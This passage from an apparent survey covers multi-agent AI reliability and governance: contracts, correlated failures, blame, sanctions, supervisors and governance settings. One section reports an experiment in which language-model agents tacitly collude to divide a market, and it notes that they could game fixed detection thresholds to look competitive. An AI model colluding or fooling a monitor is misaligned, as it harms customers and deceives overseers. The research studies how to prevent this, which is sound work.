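- preconditions that must hold at the start of a session;
- invariants, which the agent must maintain throughout, and policies, which limit its authority, for instance over tools and spending;
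- recovery actions for rules that the agent may break briefly.

Each invariant or policy is either hard or soft. Breaking a hard rule once breaches the contract, while the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers in time. The soft score is the share of soft rules that the agent meets at a given turn. An agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) if, given the preconditions, two statements hold:

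- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k turns.

For example, a refund agent might have p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, with a hard rule never to pay more than 200 dollars without approval and ten soft rules about tone and record-keeping. If it breaks one soft rule, its score is 0.9, which is acceptable. If it breaks two, it has three turns to recover. The hard rule is stricter than it may seem because the 95% applies to the entire session rather than to each turn. In a 20-turn session with independent turns, the agent can break the hard rule only about once in 390 turns.

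The framework also measures drift, which can reveal a change before the agent breaks a rule. By default, 60% of the drift score comes from broken rules and 40% from how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved reference session. A refund agent that suddenly paid refunds five times as often would raise the score even if every payment stayed below 200 dollars.

A tester needs 59 independent sessions without a breach to claim 95% compliance with 95% confidence, and 598 to claim 99.5% compliance at the same confidence level. Soft rules about tone are harder to test, because another model may have to judge whether they were followed, and that model can also be wrong.

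### Ten agents at 95%

Suppose each task passes through ten agents and succeeds only if all of them keep their contracts, which each does 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of tasks succeed. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the guaranteed success rate is only 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%, because each agent might fail on a different 5% of the tasks. The highest possible rate is 95%, which occurs when all ten fail on the same tasks.

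| Agents that each succeed 95% of the time | Guaranteed without any assumption | If failures are independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The guarantee disappears when the average reliability of m agents is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 95% for 20 agents and 75% for four. Whether failures are independent hardly matters when agents are very reliable. For ten agents to succeed together 95% of the time, each needs a reliability of 99.49% if failures are independent and 99.50% if nothing is known about how they are related. Making agents more reliable is therefore one way to avoid the problem, but verifying a reliability of about 99.5% takes about ten times as many test sessions as verifying 95%.

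Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether failures are independent. The original framework assumed that an agent's success does not depend on the internal workings of the agent before it, as long as the handover complies with the contract. In 18,000 trial tasks, one agent handed work to another, and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

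Some of this overlap would occur with any pair of agents, because some tasks are hard for every agent, so the comparison between pairs is more informative. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons. Using a different model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how differently agents fail.

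Whether shared failures are harmful depends on how the agents work together. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of the time and their failures overlap as much as in the experiment.

| | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, as a chain of tasks requires | 90.25% | 94.7% |
| Both fail, which defeats a backup | 0.25% | 4.7% |

The overlap in failures helps the chain, because the second agent mostly fails on tasks where the first has already failed. But it makes the backup nearly 19 times as likely to fail as the calculation that assumes independent failures predicts. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress this second effect.

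Measuring how often agents fail together can narrow the range of possible reliability. If three agents must all succeed and each fails on 10% of tasks, success is guaranteed on only 70% of tasks. If records show that the first two fail together on 8% of tasks, at least one of them fails on 12% instead of up to 20%, and the guarantee rises to 78%. Bhardwaj and colleagues generalise this into a calculation of the lowest reliability consistent with all the measurements, allowing for sampling error. For one chain of four agents, using 14 measured quantities instead of 10 raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%.

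They also warn against the common shortcut of fitting a standard statistical model of how failures overlap. If the model has the wrong form, more data makes the result look more precise but leaves it wrong. They prove that a confidence bound calculated this way can end up entirely above the true reliability.

Their own method needs records of the agents working together, so the ten agents that have just met can promise only 50% until they have built up a joint history. Even that figure assumes that each agent remains 95% reliable with new partners. An agent that reached 95% on clear requests from its maker's own software may do worse when another company's agent writes the requests.

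### Checking before connection or monitoring afterwards

A check before the machines start work can prevent a failure, whereas a monitor may detect it only once it has begun. In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied how much such a check can find in robots assembled from separately published software modules. Their contracts describe six aspects of a module: its inputs and outputs, its behaviour, the resources it needs, its permissions, how it recovers from errors, and its version.

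One example is a robot that fetches a medical instrument and hands it to a clinician. The navigation, grasping and handover modules exchange the right types of message, so they pass an ordinary check. But the grasping module needs a force sensor in the wrist, and this robot has only a pressure sensor in its fingertips. If a grasp fails, the grasping module tries again with more force, while the navigation module is designed on the assumption that the robot will retreat. An update can also cause problems without changing any message, for instance if the new version needs a graphics processor that the robot does not have.

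Qin and colleagues reconstructed contracts from the published interfaces of real modules that used the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. They tested whether a fixed checking program would have predicted faults that other people had documented.

| Collection | Integration faults | Predicted by contracts | Best simpler check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUST, faults reproduced by other researchers | 32 | 10 (31%) | At most 19% |
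| ROS 2 faults | 16 | 10 (62%) | At most 19% |

The checker raised no false alarms on combinations known to work, and three of the predicted failures also occurred when the researchers ran the modules. The most useful parts of the contract covered resources and version changes. The part about behaviour added little to checks that ROS 2 already performs, and no documented fault yet supports the parts about permissions and recovery.

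The check still missed 28 of the 48 faults, so it cannot replace monitoring. The researchers also wrote the contracts themselves. To test whether knowing the faults had influenced them, they asked other people to judge the combinations from the interfaces alone. These people found the same conflicts over inputs and outputs, resources and behaviour. Makers who write contracts for their own products may be less thorough or leave out facts that would put off a buyer.

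The results suggest checking for permanent conflicts before the robot moves and handling brief ones at runtime. Two modules that both need exclusive control of one motor can never work together, so the check should reject the combination. Two robots that share a doorway also compete for something only one can use at a time, but rejecting them for this reason would ban every pair of robots from the building. Their conflict lasts a few seconds and depends on when they arrive, so only a monitor or rule that operates at runtime can deal with it.

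## Holding agents to shared rules

A rule about who goes first at a doorway helps only if both robots follow it. A robot may be unable to follow it because of a fault or because it depends on someone else. Its owner may also gain by ignoring the rule. Every contract and protocol has this weakness. Researchers have tried to address it by identifying who broke the agreement, punishing violations, paying agents to cooperate, and putting a supervisor over the group.

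### Who owes the next step

When a group of programs gets stuck, it helps to know which of them failed to do its part. Lange and Scalas (2013), in *Choreography Synthesis as Contract Agreement*, adapted a formal language in which programs advertise contracts and may later break them. In their example, two buyers make a joint purchase from an online store:

1. Both buyers ask the store for the same item.
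2. The store sends a quote to buyer 1.
3. Buyer 1 tells buyer 2 whether it accepts, then tells the store.
4. The store confirms the outcome to buyer 2.

Each party advertises only its own part of this exchange. A broker, in this case the store, checks whether the parts fit together into one complete script, or choreography. If they do, parties that follow their contracts cannot deadlock.

Suppose buyer 1's program has a bug and, after receiving the quote, tries to place the order without telling buyer 2. The contract doesn't allow an order at that point, so the exchange stops, with the store and buyer 2 both waiting for buyer 1's answer. Lange and Scalas call a party culpable when the contract assigns it the next step, so only buyer 1 is culpable. Anyone with the contracts and a record of the messages can work this out without reading buyer 1's code.

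A party is often culpable in this sense only briefly and without having done anything wrong, since its culpability ends as soon as it takes its step. The definition has no deadline, so a slow program and one that will never act are equally culpable. Lange and Scalas call a program honest if it can always fulfil its contracts, whatever the others do. They proved that a system of honest programs keeps making progress, but showing that a program is honest requires analysing the program itself.

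A party can be culpable for harm that another party caused. Suppose a seller owes a buyer a tracking number, but the shipping company that has to supply it never does. If all three signed one contract, only the shipper is culpable. If the seller has a separate contract with each of the others, the seller is also culpable towards the buyer. The seller could avoid this with a contract that lets it report a delay instead of sending the number.

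Sometimes nobody is culpable for a harm. The two booksellers' programs, for example, broke no contract. Even when blame is clear, identifying who is to blame does not by itself repair the harm, so Buyer 2 is still waiting.

### Locked doors and fines

*Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, examines how to attach consequences to broken rules. A norm is a rule of behaviour, and an institution is the mechanism that enforces it. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while sanctioning allows the violation and then takes corrective action. For example, a lock that admits one robot at a time through a doorway is regimentation, and charging the owner of a robot that enters out of turn is a sanction. The lock requires physical control of the doorway, while the charge works only if the owner or a program responds to costs, and it is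 applied after any collision has happened.

Testerink's main example is a road that sends speed limits and lane instructions to self-driving cars. Car makers are unlikely to share their code, so the road authority cannot assume that every car will comply. Apart from the general drawbacks of central control, the rules should be enforced locally because neighbouring regions have their own policies, and because privacy rules may prevent one office from collecting every car's location.

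A local enforcer can observe only part of an agent's behaviour. Suppose two roadside units stand 10 kilometres apart on a road with a limit of 100 kilometres per hour. Each unit can detect a car that passes it at 120, but if a car slows down at each unit and speeds in between, they can detect it only by comparing the times at which it passed. A car that covers the distance in five minutes must have averaged 120. To make this comparison, the units have to recognise the car and share information about its movements, which privacy rules may protect.

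Sharing information does not help monitors check a liveness property such as "every car eventually lets another merge". Testerink identifies which norms a runtime monitor can check in principle and proves that the proposed monitors detect every violation of those norms.

Local enforcers also have only partial control, and they can contradict one another. One unit might order a car to move left to make room for merging traffic while the next orders it to move right to clear a lane for an ambulance. The authorities then need to give their units a rule for which order takes priority.

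### Paying for cooperation

Agents can also change one another's incentives without an outside enforcer setting the penalties. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error and can sign contracts. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any agent can veto it. If all of them sign, each can still act as it likes, but the contract changes its payoffs.

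The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. In each pair of numbers below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

| What the agents do | Without a contract | If a defector pays the other agent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only agent 2 defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both therefore cooperate and get −1, which gives them a reason to sign. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

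Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If every agent observes the full situation, contracts can depend on everything the agents do, and payments can be large enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point. The researchers also tested contracts in simulations, including one where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. No agent gains directly from cleaning, but one can pay another to do it. With a training method designed for such contracts, the agents did about as well as or better than a single controller of the whole group after a fixed amount of training.

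In this model, payments happen automatically, so no agent can break a contract. Companies using such a scheme would need somebody to hold the money and determine who defected. A payment also has no effect on a robot that breaks a rule because its sensor is faulty.

The gains may also be divided unfairly. The agent that proposes the contract can keep all of the benefit. In the dilemma above, for example, it can charge a fee of 1 for signing. The other agent then gets −2, the same as without a contract, while the proposer gets 0.

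The highest total reward for the group can also be bad for people outside it. Two sellers, for example, can use the same kind of contract to keep prices high at their customers' expense, and rules against that have to come from outside the group.

### Two sellers under three sets of rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside rules could stop language-model agents from colluding. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round they decided how much of each to produce, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. They could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history. An earlier experiment found that agents in this position divide the market, so that each firm dominates one product.

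The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** The agents simply tried to make a profit.
- **Written ban.** The agents' instructions prohibited collusion and market division, with no penalty.
- **Rules with sanctions.** A public document listed the possible states of a firm (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moved it from one to another, and how it could return to good standing. A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of collusion in the market data. Another applied the listed penalties and recorded them in a permanent log.

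Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed number of rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded those expected of firms competing independently.

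| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced the average collusion score in all six pairs. The ban made no reliable difference, in line with the earlier finding that warnings often fail when the rules still reward misconduct. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so using different suppliers would not have prevented the collusion.

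Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base the sanctions on a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from one round of collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion brings an extra 100 dollars and p is 25%, the penalty must cost at least 400 dollars. This counts only one round's profit, but in runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. Over five rounds the extra profit would be 500 dollars, so the penalty would have to cost at least 2,000 dollars.

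The programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so reading the rules was not always enough to make the agents comply. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the sanctions also gave each agent a notice every round with its current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the ban was a fixed text. A ban with the same regular feedback might have worked better.

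The detector and the collusion score also relied on similar measurements, so agents could have learned to look competitive without competing. For example, a firm had to meet a limit on market concentration before it could get relief from a fine, but that limit would still let one firm make about 77% of a product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds. Their main results concern how the firms divided production, not what customers paid.

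The experiment shows that enforceable rules can change how language-model agents behave in a small market. The conditions were favourable, though, because one authority could see each firm's entire output and take money from both.

### A corridor of correct states

Fines act on individual agents, but a supervisor can also watch and steer the group as a whole. This is the usual approach in organic computing, a field that designs technical systems to organise themselves. Richter, Mnif and colleagues proposed the standard design in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (2006). An observer measures the group's behaviour, for instance how closely its members cluster, and sends a summary to a controller. The controller compares the summary with the owner's goal and intervenes if necessary. Otherwise the agents act on their own.

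The controller in Richter (2009), *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, also learns which interventions work, and can try new ones in a simulation first. Ribock, Richter and Schmeck (2008), in *Using Organic Computing to Control Bunching Effects*, applied the design to lifts that bunch, serving the same floors at the same time. They showed how a controller could prevent this by observing the individual cabins.

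A controller needs to know when to intervene. The Restore Invariant Approach, which Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour*, describe, answers this with a single condition, the invariant. States that satisfy it form a "corridor", and inside the corridor the agents may organise themselves as they like. If a fault takes the system outside, it has to reorganise itself until the condition holds again. In temporal logic the requirement is

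□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ))

At all times (□), if the invariant INV does not hold (¬), then eventually (◇) either it holds again or Θ is true. Θ is the condition under which the system may give up. If Θ is only "the program found no solution", a program can meet the requirement by giving up immediately. A stricter version would allow giving up only when too little spare equipment is left.

Suppose four robots work in a line. Robot 1 cuts a part, robot 2 drills it, robot 3 polishes it and robot 4 packs it. The invariant says that every robot has the tools for its job, and that whenever one robot hands over a part, the next one expects it. If robot 2's drill breaks, the robots can repair the line without a central controller:

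1. Robot 2 forms a temporary coalition and asks its neighbours to join, one at a time.
2. It learns that robot 1 has no drill but robot 3 does.
3. Robots 2 and 3 swap jobs, so parts now go from robot 1 to robot 3, then to robot 2 and robot 4.
4. Robots 1 and 4 adjust where they send parts or expect them from, and the coalition dissolves.

A small program, the result checker, compares every proposed arrangement with the invariant before the robots adopt it. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the checker is reliable, not the method of finding arrangements. Nafz and colleagues also proved that restoring the invariant inside the coalition restores it for the whole system, provided that nothing else fails outside. Few of the properties discussed so far are global requirements that a small group of agents can repair locally.

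The checker covers only part of the process. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (2016) also recommends testing that a reorganisation starts exactly when it should and that the new arrangement reaches the agents correctly. If robot 4 never receives notice of the swap, it will wait for parts from robot 3 that never come.

Rep
air also has practical limits. *Formal modeling and verification of self-\*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) explains that the affected agents must first enter a state in which they cannot disturb the change, which may mean stopping work. Every repair also uses up spare capacity. If no other robot has a drill, the line may have to stop in a fail-safe state, which usually preserves safety properties but not liveness. The corridor also excludes only what its designers thought of, so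 an invariant about tools and handovers would not prevent a stand-off at a doorway.

### Does a supervisor bring back the centre?

Nafz and colleagues themselves warn that supervising agents centrally creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures*, add that a controller with fixed computing power cannot direct an ever larger number of agents. If it needs 5 milliseconds for each decision and must decide for every car ten times a second, it can handle only 20 cars. Its orders also arrive late. If observing, deciding and replying take half a second, a car travelling at 14 metres per second has moved 7 metres by the time it receives the order.

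Cakar and colleagues compared two ways to supervise a simulated junction where cars from the west and the south blocked each other. Both gave priority to the cars that had waited longest. In the centralised version, one controller added up the waiting times in each direction and stopped one of the two streams. In the distributed version, every car had its own observer and controller, which detected only the cars next to it.

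These methods can prioritise different cars. Suppose three cars from the west have each waited 4 steps and one car from the south has waited 10. The central controller lets the western cars go first because their waits total 12 steps. The local rule stops a car only if the car in conflict with it has waited longer, so it gives the southern car priority over each western car, but it does not resolve ties. Cakar and colleagues expected central control to suit traffic with few conflicts and distributed control to suit more complex traffic, with the best solution somewhere in between.

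A supervisor is a single point of failure, which is a strong objection if it has to approve every action but a weak one if it only steps in when something goes wrong. Suppose it is out of action 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If robots need its permission to enter a doorway, no robot can enter one during those nine hours. If it intervenes only when it detects a deadlock, the robots keep working, and the only loss is that some deadlocks last longer.

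A distributed supervisor needs no central machine, but it still requires agreement. Somebody has to write the invariant, and every maker has to build it into its agents. In the production line, robot 3 must also report its tools accurately and accept a new job from robot 2. This is easy to arrange if one company owns both robots, but a competitor might have no reason to make its robot cooperate.

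### Safe agents or a safe environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that the environment agents share deserves as much investment as the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats may turn back next time. Laws, reputation and social norms help prevent this among people, but Bariach and Law say AI agents have nothing comparable yet. Well-behaved agents could therefore lose out to those that ignore the rules.

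There is a good case for concentrating on making the agents reliable instead. A fine comes too late if a robot has already injured somebody or an agent has leaked confidential records. Fines also deter only agents that respond to them, and only from detectable violations. A reliable agent behaves well even where nobody enforces the rules. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential, and that safer agents generally make the environment safer.

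Reliable agents also make enforcement work better. Suppose 1,000 agents use a platform whose staff can investigate 20 cases a day. If 1% of the agents break a rule each day, the staff can investigate all 10 cases. If 5% do, there are 50 cases and the probability of punishment falls to 40%. The penalty would then have to be two and a half times as large for the same effect, by the deterrence condition above.

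An agent that will not cause irreversible harm is better protection against it than a penalty afterwards. But even reliable agents need a shared rule to resolve a conflict like the one at the doorway.

### Which measures need a common authority

Whether anyone can impose a shared rule depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The framework's main conclusion is that a single organisation is less able to apply the available controls in each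 successive situation.

The table applies this division to the measures described above.

| Measure | One organisation | Several with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who broke an agreement | It can read all its own logs | Members need a common record | Each party can judge only its own exchanges |
| Fines | Rarely needed, since it can change or stop the agent | An operator can collect them if the rules allow it | Nobody has the power to collect them |
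| Payments between agents | It can set the agents' rewards itself | An operator can hold deposits | Both sides need a payment service they trust |
| Supervisor of the whole | It can install one | Members must grant access | Nobody has access to every agent |

An organisation does not always control the agents it owns. If a supplier allows a robot only to report its position, the warehouse that owns the robot needs the supplier's agreement to command it, much as it would if another company owned the robot.

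In an open environment, agents can still refuse to deal with a partner that broke an agreement, without needing an authority. But they must be able to recognise that partner when they meet it again, because an agent that could return under a new name would lose little by cheating. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing foundations that other controls depend on. A company cannot supply such a standard alone, because the makers of other agents must adopt it too.
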